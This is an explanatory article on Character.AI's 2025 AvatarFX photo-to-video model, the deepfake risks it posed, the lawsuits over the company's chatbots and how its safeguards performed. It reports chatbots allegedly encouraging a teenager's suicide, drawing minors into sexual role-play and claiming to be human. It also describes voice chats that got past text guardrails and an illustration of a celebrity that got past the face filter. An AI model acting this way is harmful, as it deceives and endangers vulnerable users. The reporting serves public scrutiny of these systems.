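# Character.AI's AvatarFX: the April 2025 launch of a photo-to-video model and the deepfake concerns it raised

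## Character.AI and the lawsuits it faced in April 2025

On 22 April 2025 the American chatbot company Character.AI announced AvatarFX, a model that turns a single image into a video of a character speaking or singing. The image could be a photograph of a real person, so critics warned that people would use the model to make deepfakes. At the time, the company was defending two lawsuits in which parents blamed its chatbots for serious harm to their children and, in one case, for a 14-year-old's death.

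A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Making one requires the person's likeness, meaning recognisable features such as their face and voice. A text-to-video model works from a written description alone, while an image-to-video model starts from a picture, so a user can give it a photo of a real person and get a video of that person. TechCrunch's *Character.AI unveils AvatarFX, an AI video model to create lifelike chatbots* raised the concern that users would upload photos of celebrities or acquaintances and make them appear to say something incriminating. One common precaution is a watermark, which can warn viewers that AI made the video but leaves the person in it just as recognisable.

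### The company and its product

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built language models at Google before leaving in November 2021 to found Character.AI. They opened the service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Users create many of its characters. To make one, a user supplies a name, a picture, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and, optionally, a longer "definition", which often contains sample dialogue. After the greeting, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes everything the character says. The maker can keep the character private, share it by link or open it to everyone, but cannot read other people's conversations with it. This account comes from the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which began the Florida lawsuit.

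People used the service mainly for conversation and role-play. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), a report by NPR's Bobby Allyn, described millions of bots, including imitations of parents, girlfriends, therapists, and celebrities such as Elon Musk and Billie Eilish. So the company had a problem with likenesses well before it had a video model. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) recounted that in 2024 the BBC found bots on the site impersonating two British teenagers who had died.

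The characters had also been getting steadily more lifelike. Around March 2024, Character.AI made voices available to all users, who could choose one from a library or upload a sample. It added two-way voice calls in June. Megan Garcia, the plaintiff in Florida, argues in her complaint that each step made it harder for a child to tell fiction from reality. TechCrunch raised a similar concern about video, suggesting that if text alone could manipulate people emotionally, relationships with characters that had moving faces might feel even more real.

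Character.AI had a large audience, and much of it was young. In December 2024 the service had over 20 million monthly users, and the average app user spent 98 minutes a day on it, slightly more than on TikTok, according to TechCrunch's *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens*. The minimum age was 13, but the number of minors is hard to establish because the company relied on users to give their own ages. By autumn 2025 fewer than 10 percent of users were reporting an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, and I expect that figure understates the true share.

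The basic service was free. Subscribers to c.ai+ paid $9.99 a month to get faster replies, skip the waiting room and try new features early. According to Garcia's complaint, the service had about 139,000 subscribers and cost $30 million a month to run. On those figures, subscriptions brought in roughly $1.4 million a month, less than a twentieth of the running costs.

In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal worth about $2.7 billion and hired back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their staff, but did not buy the company. Dominic Perella, the general counsel, became interim chief executive and told TechCrunch that Character.AI was an entertainment platform, not a companion service. Garcia's lawyers alleged that the 18 months of financing from Google amounted to a wind-down period, after which nothing of lasting value would remain.

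### The Florida case

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died at 14. The defendants are Character Technologies (Character.AI's legal name), its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet.

She alleges that her son became dependent on the app, especially on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character that he believed he had fallen in love with. She says the chatbots drew him into sexual conversations, his sleep and schoolwork suffered, and he became depressed. She also alleges that a chatbot encouraged him to take his own life, and that the company didn't offer help or alert his parents when he expressed suicidal thoughts. No court had tested these allegations by April 2025.

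Garcia's main legal theory is product liability, which the National Law Review summarised as covering a defective, unreasonably dangerous product that causes physical harm. She argues that the design was unsafe for minors and that the company failed to warn parents. She also claims negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and breach of Florida's consumer protection law. She argues that Google helped create the product by contributing money, staff and technology.

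Who writes a character's words matters a good deal, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. Garcia's lawyers therefore set out to show that the company's model, not the user who designed the character, produces the replies. In June 2024, a tester opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character instructed never to kiss anyone or be sexual. Within a few exchanges, the character was role-playing a kiss. This was one short test by one side's lawyers, but it illustrates how little control a character's maker might have.

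The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on 24 January 2025. Character.AI's main argument rested on the First Amendment right to free speech. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, found considerable precedent for this argument, because courts have often dismissed claims that media companies' content led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech, which, as Calvert noted, would let the court avoid deciding whether a chatbot or its creator is the speaker. Its third argument was that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas. Google said it was a separate company with no role in the death, and the founders denied personal liability.

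Garcia answered on 21 March. As Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reported, she argued that a chatbot's outputs are "probabilistic computations", not speech, and that a listener's rights depend on a human speaker, whom nobody in the case had identified. She also made a narrower argument that seems harder to answer. Some of the defects she alleges, such as the lack of age checks, have nothing to do with what the chatbot says, so a court could order a remedy for them without ruling on speech.

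When the company announced AvatarFX, these motions were still pending. Judge Anne Conway was due to hear them on 28 April, according to Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. A motion to dismiss asks whether a plaintiff could win even if every alleged fact were true, so neither outcome would have established what happened to Sewell Setzer. (Conway let the case proceed that May, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.)

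### The Texas case

The same lawyers filed a second suit against the same defendants on 9 December 2024, in federal court in eastern Texas. Two mothers, A.F. and A.R., sued on behalf of a 17-year-old boy, J.F., and an 11-year-old girl, B.R.

J.F., who is autistic, began using the app at 15, in about April 2023. His parents had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+ until July 2024. According to the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence* (2024), he then lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and became violent when his parents limited his screen time. His mother found the conversations that November. She alleges that chatbots introduced him to self-harm, discouraged him from telling his parents about it and turned him against them. One bot used Billie Eilish's name and persona, and the families accuse the company of exploiting celebrities'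 names, images and voices to win his trust.

Headlines focused on the allegation that a chatbot had suggested J.F. kill his parents. The bot said it was not surprised by news of children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and added that it had "no hope" for his. The message was alarming for a teenager to read, but it did not instruct him to kill them. Elsewhere in the record, a character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested calling a hotline. The families cite this as evidence of inconsistency, since the app had no standard response to self-harm. Users could edit a bot's replies, which were then labeled "edited", but the families' lawyers told NPR that none of the logs they cited had been edited.

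B.R. was nine when she started using the app. Her mother alleges that it exposed her to "hypersexualized" content over a long period and that she developed sexualised behaviour prematurely.

The legal claims largely match those in Florida, but the families also accuse Google of aiding and abetting, and Character.AI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of federal privacy law. They also asked for a more drastic remedy than in Florida, that the court take the app offline until the company could show it had fixed the defects.

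Character.AI declined to discuss the suit, but a spokesperson told NPR that it had guardrails for teenagers, including a separate model. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reported in March that Google and the founders first argued that the app's terms of service required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. The families' complaint had already disavowed any agreement the children might have accepted, on the ground that they were minors. J.F.'s mother later told a Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of A.F* (2025), that the contract capped the company's liability at $100.

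Judge Roy Payne granted the requests to send the families' claims to arbitration in a brief order that did not decide whether the claims were true. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) reported the order on 23 April, the day after the AvatarFX announcement.

### The protections in place at launch

Character.AI had added most of its protections for teenagers in the six months before the launch. Around the time of the Florida suit, it introduced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention hotline when self-harm came up. In December 2024, days after the Texas suit, it announced a separate model for users under 18, designed to give tamer responses on subjects such as romance and violence. It was also developing classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block sensitive content in users' messages and bots' replies.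 Other changes included a notice after an hour of use, stronger reminders that characters are not real people, and warnings against taking professional advice from bots that called themselves therapists or doctors. At first, teenagers could dismiss the hourly notice, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

The teen model could protect only users whom the company knew to be teenagers, so a child who entered an adult's birth date would get the adult version. Teenagers who gave their real age were not always protected either. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested accounts modelled on teenagers and published its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) on 10 April, twelve days before the launch. The chatbots refused many of the written prompts. When testers switched to voice, some found that the guardrails seemed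 to vanish, and one character engaged in sexual role-play with a user who had given an age of 14. The organisation rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised against any use by under-18s. The testers were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the results cannot show how often an ordinary teenager would meet it. They do show, as the company prepared to add video, that protections which worked in text could fail in another medium.

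Character.AI launched Parental Insights, its first tool for parents, on 25 March 2025. It sent parents a weekly email showing how much time their child spent on the service each day, which characters the child talked to most and for how long, but not the content of the conversations. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) quoted the education researcher Julia Freeland Fisher, who saw some value in letting parents spot heavy use, while other experts dismissed parental controls as a "band-aid" on a much bigger problem.

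In its report on AvatarFX, TechCrunch objected that controls work only when people use them, and that children often use technology in ways their parents don't know about. Parents received Parental Insights reports only if their teenager switched the feature on and entered a parent's email address. The parents in both lawsuits said they had not known their children were using Character.AI, so the reports would probably not have reached them.

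## What AvatarFX does and how it animates a photo

Character.AI introduced AvatarFX in a blog post, most of which C# Corner's *CharacterAI Launches AvatarFX AI Video Model for Lifelike Chatbots* reproduced. TestingCatalog's *New AvatarFX model lets Character AI users create realistic avatars* dated the post to 21 April 2025, but the company's message on X shown in that article is dated 22 April. SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI unveils AvatarFX to make images into lifelike chatbots* (2025) also dated the unveiling to Tuesday, 22 April, so that is the safer date.

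That week, the model was in closed beta, a test release limited to "a small group of creators", according to ETCentric's *Character.AI Introduces New Video Generator in Closed Beta* (2025). Everyone else could join a waiting list. Character.AI said it would build AvatarFX into its main product "over the coming months", starting with paying subscribers, but gave no launch date.

### The features the company claimed

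According to the company, AvatarFX matches a character's speech or song to an audio track, moves the face, hands and body, and keeps everything consistent from frame to frame, even in long clips. Generated video often lacks this consistency, and TechRadar's *Character.AI's newest feature can bring a picture to uncanny life* joked that an avatar should not grow a third eyebrow between sentences. The company also said that one video could include several speakers taking turns, and that the model worked on photorealistic people, 2D and 3D cartoons, mythical creatures, pets and even objects with faces.

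The company presented the image input as a way to give users creative control. Someone who has drawn a character can animate that exact drawing instead of describing it in words and hoping the model produces something similar.

At launch, the public evidence for these capabilities was demonstration footage the company had picked. ETCentric found the footage convincing but noted that the company had not disclosed the videos' resolution or length. The post also gave no figures for the size of the model or its training data, and no measurements against competitors. TestingCatalog reported that AvatarFX was meant to avoid the length or resolution limits of rivals such as Pika and Runway Gen-3, but nobody outside the beta could check that.

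### From a photo and a script to a video

A user provides a picture and some words for the character to say, and Character.AI's own text-to-speech model turns the words into audio. When the company later released the tool, users could choose a voice and type dialogue, or upload a soundtrack instead, according to The Decoder's *Character.AI moves toward social networking with animated AI avatars*. The upload option matters for deepfakes because the voice in the video need not come from the company's model.

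A second model, a diffusion model, then generates frames to match the audio. It is trained by adding noise to videos and learning to remove it. To make a new video, it starts with random noise and removes it over several steps, guided by the picture and the audio. The company called its version "flow-based", which refers to how the model gets from noise to video, and built it on the DiT architecture.

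DiT stands for diffusion transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and in a video model it relates each small patch of the video to other patches, which helps a face keep its shape as it moves. (ETCentric repeated another outlet's claim that DiT means "Document Image Transformer", but that is an unrelated model for analysing scanned pages.)

Each cleaning step runs a large network again, so the number of steps largely determines how much computation a video requires. Character.AI reduced that computation through distillation, which trains a faster model to reproduce a slower one's output in fewer steps. SiliconANGLE reported that this did not degrade quality. The company more cautiously claimed "minimal loss in quality" and published no measurement of the loss.

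The company said it chose training videos in many styles, from realistic humans to objects with faces, and filtered out low-quality ones. That variety probably matters a lot for animating cartoons and pets, whose faces don't move quite like human faces. The post did not say where the videos came from.

### TalkingMachines, the closest published method

The company's researchers published a much fuller account of a related system in June 2025. *TalkingMachines* (Low and Wang, 2025) describes a model that animates a character from a single image quickly enough for a live video call. In their demonstration, a user speaks through a web browser, an audio language model produces a spoken reply, and the video model animates the character as it talks.

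No source says that TalkingMachines and AvatarFX are the same system. Low and Wang's paper and project page don't mention AvatarFX. Moen (2025), drawing on the company's blog, wrote in *Character.AI Unveils Real-Time AI Video Technology with TalkingMachines* that the new model "builds on" AvatarFX, which suggests two related systems. TalkingMachines was also not a product at that point. Neowin stressed in *Character.AI unveils TalkingMachines for real-time, "FaceTime-style" video generation* that people could not yet use it in the app.

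Still, it is the company's closest published method. Both systems use a flow-based diffusion transformer and distillation, generate movement from audio, and are designed to produce long videos with more than one speaker. The general approach probably applies to AvatarFX, but the figures below may not.

Low and Wang started with Wan 2.1, an existing image-to-video model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and added layers for handling sound, which brought the total to 18 billion. ETCentric passed on a report that Character.AI had built AvatarFX's base model "from the ground up", which would be a difference between the two. The company's post makes no such claim, and the report also contained the mistake about DiT.

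Low and Wang collected 1.5 million training clips of people, each at least four seconds long and most with a single speaker. They first adapted Wan to these clips and to a smaller picture, with an area of 512 by 512 pixels. Next they trained the new audio layers while leaving the rest of the model frozen, so it could learn to synchronise lips without losing its existing ability to generate movement. The last stage was distillation. The three stages together took about 3,300 GPU-days on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to running 3,300 chips for one day. Low and Wang point out that this is modest for a model of this kind, because Wan's developers had already done the training that required the most computation.

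**Turning noise into video.** The model works on a compressed version of the video, in which 21 "latent" frames stand for 81 ordinary ones. Each latent frame is a large grid of numbers. In training, the computer takes the numbers for a real clip, x₁, and mixes them with random noise, x₀, in a proportion set by t, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean clip):

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The model receives the mixture and must predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀, which is the direction and speed of travel from the noise to the clip.

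If one number in the grid has a noise value of 0.2 and a true value of 1.0, then at t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the correct velocity is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Moving at that velocity for the remaining half of the path adds 0.4, which brings 0.6 to the true value of 1.0. If the model predicts a velocity of 0.7 instead, its squared error is 0.01, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that error across millions of numbers at once.

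To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise. It has no x₁ from which to calculate the velocity, so it predicts one from the picture, a text description and the audio, moves a little way in that direction, and predicts again. It usually can't finish in one step, because many different videos are still possible from pure noise and the first prediction is a blurry average of them.

Wan had no way to take in audio, so Low and Wang added audio cross-attention to make the face follow the sound. A transformer uses attention to compute how much each piece of its input should influence another. Here, pieces of the video draw on pieces of the soundtrack. Each latent frame can use only the audio within a window five latent frames wide, centred on itself, because the shape of a mouth depends on the sounds being made around that moment. A mask also concentrates the effect on the face so that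 the audio doesn't disturb the background.

A model trained only on people talking might keep moving a character's lips when the character should be listening, so Low and Wang gave their model a speaking mode and a silence mode. They ran their training clips through SyncNet, a program that scores how well a face matches a soundtrack. When a clip showed several people, they counted the best match as the speaker and the others as silent. For silent faces, the model received a fixed signal in place of the audio. Switching that signal on makes a character appear to listen, and switching it between two characters lets them take turns. AvatarFX may handle several speakers in a similar way, but Character.AI has not explained that feature.

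Wan generates a whole clip at once, and every frame can influence every other. That improves quality but rules out live video, because the first frame isn't ready until the last one is. Low and Wang's faster model generates short chunks in order, each three latent frames long. If each chunk relied only on the one before, the video would drift, as small errors built up and the character gradually turned into someone else.

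Low and Wang let each chunk draw on itself, the chunk before it, and the first chunk, which contains the original image. The previous chunk keeps the movement smooth, and the first supplies a clean reference for the face. The model uses the same amount of earlier video however long the clip runs, so memory needs don't grow with length. They say this allows videos of any length without accumulating errors, but they report no separate measurement of how accurate a face remains after, say, ten minutes.

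This design is relevant to deepfake concerns because the model uses the photo in every chunk, not just as the starting frame. A good system of this type will therefore tend to preserve a real person's likeness throughout the video.

Before distillation, the model had to run its network 24 times to produce its output. It took 12 steps and ran the network twice at each one, as part of a technique called guidance that makes the result follow its inputs more closely. Distillation cut the number of runs from 24 to two.

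Low and Wang trained a fast "student" model from a slow "teacher" using distribution matching distillation. This method compares the range of videos the student produces with the range it should produce, and adjusts the student to make the two harder to tell apart. The student doesn't have to copy the teacher step by step, which is useful because it generates video in chunks, while the teacher generates whole clips. Once the student was good enough, Low and Wang added some of its own videos to the training data to help it with styles that the real clips did not cover.

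They tested four versions of the student on an internal set of videos, mostly realistic footage of people talking. The best version used four steps and chunks of seven latent frames, while the version that needed the least computation used two steps and chunks of three. It scored 238 against the best version's 208 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video, where lower is better, making it about 14 percent worse. Its lip-sync confidence score was about 7 percent lower. But it needed only one H100 chip for diffusion instead of four, plus one more to convert the compressed result back into ordinary frames. With those two chips, the system could generate video faster than it played.

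This gives only a partial idea of what "minimal loss in quality" might mean. Low and Wang compared fast versions with each other, not with the original 24-evaluation model, so the total loss in quality from the speed-up is unknown. They also acknowledge that they added sound late in training and that the audio layers learned from relatively little data, which limits the model on more varied or difficult audio. That could well include singing, which the company advertised for AvatarFX, but the TalkingMachines paper deals only with speech.

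### Why one photo makes it easier to imitate a private person

Deepfakes used to require far more material. In February 2020, the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reported that a somewhat realistic one generally took hundreds or thousands of images of the person's face. Celebrities and government leaders were the most common subjects because few other people had been photographed that much.

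*If Mona Lisa Could Talk* described a method from Egor Zakharov and colleagues at Samsung that could animate a face from a handful of pictures, or even one, after training on thousands of videos of other people. Later systems use the same idea. The model learns how faces move from videos of other people, so the target's photo only has to show what that person's face looks like. The model infers the rest, such as the teeth behind a closed mouth. Someone who knows the person well might notice a mistake, but a stranger has nothing to compare it with.

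Other systems had animated single photos before AvatarFX. *VASA-1* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) produced a talking face in real time from one still and a speech recording. Low and Wang say that such systems need little computing power because they reduce movement to a compact code designed for faces, but that this makes them hard to extend to whole bodies or cartoons. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the progress from Wav2Lip, which edited only the mouth in existing footage, to VLOGGER, which could animate the upper body and hands from one image. By May 2026, Runway (2026) described live, high-definition characters made from any single image.

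AvatarFX would add ease of use on an already popular service. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, shows that at the time, without such a service, customising an image generator to depict a particular individual took as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. This still required some technical skill, and it produced a model for making still images. Character.AI planned to do the computing itself and offer users a single "Generate" button.

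The difference matters most for people who aren't famous. A teacher or a classmate may not have 20 clear photos online, let alone a thousand, but one profile picture or group photo is easy to find and can be copied without that person's help. TechRadar invited readers to consider which of their friends' selfies would work best for a Shakespearean monologue. The same steps would produce the incriminating statements that TechCrunch had warned about.

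A photo doesn't contain a person's voice, so a convincing imitation of someone the audience knows would also need a recording. Users could supply one, because Character.AI had let them upload voice samples since 2024 and later accepted whole soundtracks in AvatarFX. A viewer who has never heard the person speak may be convinced even by the wrong voice. The company's main protection for private people was to alter uploaded human faces so that nobody could recognise them, which meant removing the likeness that a good image-to-video model preserves.

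## The safeguards, the deepfake criticism and the first public test

Character.AI's April 2025 announcement, which C# Corner reproduced, listed six safeguards. The company promised to alter faces, filter dialogue, block photos of minors and well-known people, watermark every video, ban impersonation in its terms of use, and enforce those terms with a "one-strike" rule. The first three apply before anyone sees a video. The watermark stays with the video, while the terms and the one-strike rule matter mainly after somebody has misused the tool.

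### What each safeguard could stop

The company called the alteration of faces "AI-based anonymization" and said it would make individuals "not recognizable". This protection doesn't depend on the user's honesty or require the software to identify the person in the picture. If it works, a user who uploads a neighbour's photo gets a video of someone who doesn't look like the neighbour.

TechRadar wrote that the tool scrambled faces so they were no longer exact likenesses, which is a much weaker standard than making them unrecognisable. How much a face must change to prevent recognition depends on who is watching. Friends may also know a person by their hair, glasses, clothes or the room behind them, and the company did not say whether it altered any of those. It also did not say how often acquaintances could still identify someone after the alteration. Users who want to animate their own photos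 presumably also get a face that doesn't look like theirs.

The system would refuse photos of high-profile politicians and other public figures altogether, according to Digital Camera World's *AI is making the stuff of fantasy novels real*. A block like this normally compares an uploaded face with a list of known ones, so it protects only the people on the list. A senator is an obvious entry, but a mayor, a head teacher or someone who went viral last week may well be missing. The company did not define "notable figures".

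Blocking photos of minors is a different problem, because software has to judge from the picture whether someone looks under 18. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old often look alike, so a company that wants to miss fewer minors has to refuse more young adults. Character.AI described its tools as "industry-leading" but did not name them or give error rates. If the block misses a minor, the software should still alter the face, so a single mistake may not produce a deepfake.

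The dialogue filter checks scripts for harmful content. It can catch threats, slurs and sexual language, which are recognizable from the words alone, but it is poorly suited to catching incriminating fakes. "I took the money from the club account" contains nothing offensive, and does harm only when a video attributes it to a real person who never said it. Uploaded soundtracks may be another gap, because the company described filters on "user dialogues" and did not say whether it also transcribed and checked audio.

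Character.AI's chat filters had a poor record. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers working with the American advocacy group ParentsTogether Action posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 bots. They logged 669 harmful replies, roughly one every five minutes, although in December 2024 the company had limited what bots could say to teenagers. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects on purpose, and a short typed script is easier to check than a long, improvised conversation, so the AvatarFX filter could well have done better.

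The terms of use banned impersonation, bullying and unauthorised use of protected intellectual property, and violators would lose access after one strike. These rules gave the company grounds to act, and the prospect of a ban might put off a casual prankster. But they can't prevent a first offence, and the company can enforce them only when it learns of a violation. If someone shares a fake of a colleague in a private group, the colleague may never see it to report it.

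The impersonation rule is also vague. ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, which captured Character.AI's community guidelines in May 2026, noted that they forbid using a person's name or likeness outside "permissible contexts" but don't define those contexts. Enforcement in chat also looked weak. ParentsTogether's researchers talked to bots based on Timothée Chalamet, Patrick Mahomes and Chappell Roan, and could not tell whether the celebrities had consented. A bot the researchers published themselves went live immediately, apparently without any safety review.

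### How well watermarks survive

Character.AI said the watermark would "clearly indicate" that a video was not real footage, which implies a visible mark. It did not say whether the files would also carry a hidden one.

OpenAI's video generator Sora used both. Within a week of its release in autumn 2025, people were posting tutorials on removing the visible mark, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks fake videos online, told Axios that some removal tools were nearly perfect, especially on simple videos. Many AvatarFX clips would be simple, with one character talking against a still background.

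Hidden credentials are data attached to a file that record how it was made. They help ordinary viewers only if social platforms preserve and display them. According to the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms, and all eight stripped out the credentials. Only YouTube added a warning, which it tucked away in the clip's description.

A larger audit by the news site Indicator found somewhat better results. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The audit did not cover AvatarFX, so it is better evidence of what happens to AI videos once people share them than of the strength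 of Character.AI's own mark.

Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) summarised a Microsoft report on three techniques: cryptographically secured records of a file's origin, imperceptible watermarks, and digital fingerprints that help match copies of a file. The report concluded that no single technique can reliably distinguish AI content from authentic media, and that relying too heavily on one could mislead the public. For example, viewers who learn to look for a watermark may trust a fake if someone has removed its watermark.

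### The critics' case and the company's answers

In an April TechCrunch article, Amanda Silberling warned of incriminating fakes of celebrities and acquaintances. For example, a fake video of a teacher confessing to a crime could spread through a school in an afternoon, and a correction might never reach everyone who saw it. Character.AI's answer was to block the photo or alter the face, which deals with the problem directly if it works.

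Silberling also argued that although people could already make convincing fake videos, adding the technology to a popular consumer product would make irresponsible use more likely. This is a good response to the objection that AvatarFX offered forgers nothing new, because a bored 15-year-old would probably use a service they already knew, even if a determined forger could go elsewhere. The company did not address this point in its announcement, though its safeguards would apply to everyone who used the service, whereas someone running a model on their own computer might face none.

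The safeguards were also impossible to verify while access was so limited, ETCentric reported, citing Silberling's article. Character.AI said it was prioritising safety "even in this testing phase". A small test is a sensible way to find faults before a wider release, but the company controlled who took part, and its announcement contained no test results.

EMARKETER's *Character AI's video avatars could deepen user engagement, risk parasocial AI relationships* described a separate concern, that video could deepen users' one-sided attachments to chatbots, like those people form with celebrities or fictional characters. Common Sense Media had already concluded that the company designed its companions to create emotional bonds, and that they sometimes claimed to be real. ParentsTogether later logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addiction, including bots that fabricated evidence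 that they were human. A moving, speaking face could make such claims more persuasive. Parents suing the company already blamed its chatbots for their children's dependence.

Character.AI could point to the watermark and its existing protections for teenagers, including the parental reports that SiliconANGLE described alongside the launch. But none of the six AvatarFX safeguards addresses attachment, so a video of a fictional boyfriend saying something affectionate could pass them all. AvatarFX's effect on attachment is uncertain, because the evidence for this worry comes from text and voice chats, and AvatarFX made clips rather than live conversations.

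### The June release and TechCrunch's test

Character.AI began a gradual rollout in May 2025. TestingCatalog's *Character.AI shifts to media-rich platform with Scenes and social feed* (2025) dates the announcement of the general release to 2 June. ForkLog's *Character.AI Introduces AI-Generated Video Creation* (2025) reported the next day that the tool was open to all users, who could make up to five videos a day. The limit would hinder mass production, but it would not stop someone from making a single video to humiliate a classmate.

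When TechCrunch tried the tool with a photo of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, it altered his face, but it accepted an illustration of Elon Musk. The Decoder relayed the finding that illustrations of celebrities could get past the safeguards. TechCrunch could not test uploaded audio because the feature was not working well enough at the time, according to ETCentric's *Character.AI Goes Wide with AvatarFX, Adds Mobile Features*.

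Under the rules announced in April, Character.AI blocked only photos of minors and notable people, but the June reports describe the rules differently. TechCrunch reported in June that the company blocked photos of real people and also obscured their likeness. Taken literally, both can't happen to the same photo, because a blocked photo produces no video.

"Blocks" is most likely loose wording, meaning that the tool keeps a real person's likeness out of the video. This fits ForkLog's report that the platform blocks characters based on real people, "altering them to be less recognizable". It also fits the test, in which the tool altered Zuckerberg's photo instead of refusing it.

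That result is still odd under the April rules. Zuckerberg is a notable figure, so the tool should have refused the photo. The block may have failed, with the alteration serving as a backup. Or the company may have left him off its list, or switched from blocking famous people to altering their likenesses. The June reports do not show which of these happened.

Two images are too few to show much about the safeguards' reliability. Software that failed on half of all photos would pass a one-photo test half the time. To be 95 percent confident that it failed on fewer than 1 photo in 100, testers would need about 300 randomly chosen photos in a row without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zuckerberg is also one of the most photographed people in the world, so the result may not carry over to a blurry snapshot of a private person. The Musk illustration shows that a gap existed, but not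 how often other drawings got through or whether the company later closed the gap.

### Four cases

AvatarFX should reject a photo of a senator, because the April rules cover high-profile politicians. This is inferred from the policy, since neither of TechCrunch's two examples was a politician. If the block failed, the Zuckerberg result suggests that the tool would alter the face instead.

The tool should refuse a classmate's photo if the classmate looks underage, and otherwise alter the face, though both outcomes are inferred. The dialogue filter would probably not stop an invented confession, so protecting the classmate would depend almost entirely on the altered face. Even if the alteration works, other pupils might identify the classmate from a team shirt or a name in the script.

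Of these cases, only the drawing of a celebrity has a documented result, the illustration of Musk. Character.AI had promised to alter "human photos", and software that looks for photographed faces may not recognize a drawing as one, though this explanation is an inference. Few people would mistake a moving cartoon for real footage. A photorealistic painting could be more deceptive, and the watermark and the ban on impersonation would then be among the few protections left.

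An altered face with a real person's name and voice is harder to deal with. In chat, users could make a custom voice from a clip of 10 to 15 seconds, according to Digital Trends, and ParentsTogether found celebrity bots with voices designed to sound like the real person. Both reports concern chat, so the risk in AvatarFX is inferred. A video with an altered face could still identify its target by name and voice. The wrong face would expose a fake of a film star, but it might not expose a fake of a local doctor whom viewers know only by name. The terms ban such impersonation, but the company announced no check that would match voices or names to real people.

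### How OpenAI and Google handled real faces

According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), Sora users could animate photos of family and friends and keep their likenesses if they attested that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter controls to these videos, especially when someone looked young, and watermarked them when users shared them. It also scanned transcripts of generated speech for violations.

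For honest users, this was more useful than AvatarFX, because a video of their family still looked like their family. But a dishonest user could make a false statement, and the person in the photo had no chance to object beforehand. The design is no longer available in the Sora app, which OpenAI shut down on 26 April 2026. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the company would close access for outside developers on 24 September.

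To make an avatar on Google's YouTube, an adult channel owner records their own face and voice live and performs actions when prompted, with no other faces in the background. Only the owner can use the avatar to make original videos, which carry AI labels and watermarks. Other people may be able to remix a published video, but the owner can opt out.

Requiring a live recording protects much better against the classmate case, because a photo of someone else is not enough to create an avatar. That protection depends on the live check, and the requirement rules out some harmless uses, such as animating an old photo of a grandparent. Character.AI could have required live recordings for human faces while accepting pictures of pets and cartoons. But it would have had to refuse ordinary photos of people, and would still have needed a way to recognise drawings of them.

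## AvatarFX from general release to the sale of Character.AI

Character.AI opened AvatarFX to everyone in June 2025. According to Mehta (2025), in *Character.AI is adding a social feed to its app*, the company added a social feed to its website that month and to its mobile apps on 4 August. Users could post their AvatarFX videos there, along with generated images, chat excerpts, cards introducing their characters, and "streams" in which characters debate or perform.

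Users could make videos of the site's characters "or of anything else" from an image and a short script, according to the company, as quoted in ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named 'Feed'*. Other users could then remix a post with one tap.

The feed gave people who made deepfakes an audience inside the app. Remixing could also leave the person depicted with several versions to track down. But the company can see public posts and other users can report them, which isn't true of a clip sent to a private group.

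Tom's Guide's *Character.AI just launched an AI-powered social feed* confirmed that users could flag posts, but noted the company had not explained how strictly it would moderate them. Flagging works best when viewers can tell something is wrong. Strangers have no reason to flag a plausible fake clip of a local doctor, and the doctor may not have an account.

### Teenagers lost chat but kept video

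On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its chatbots for users under 18. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit to zero by 25 November. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Nolan reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children.

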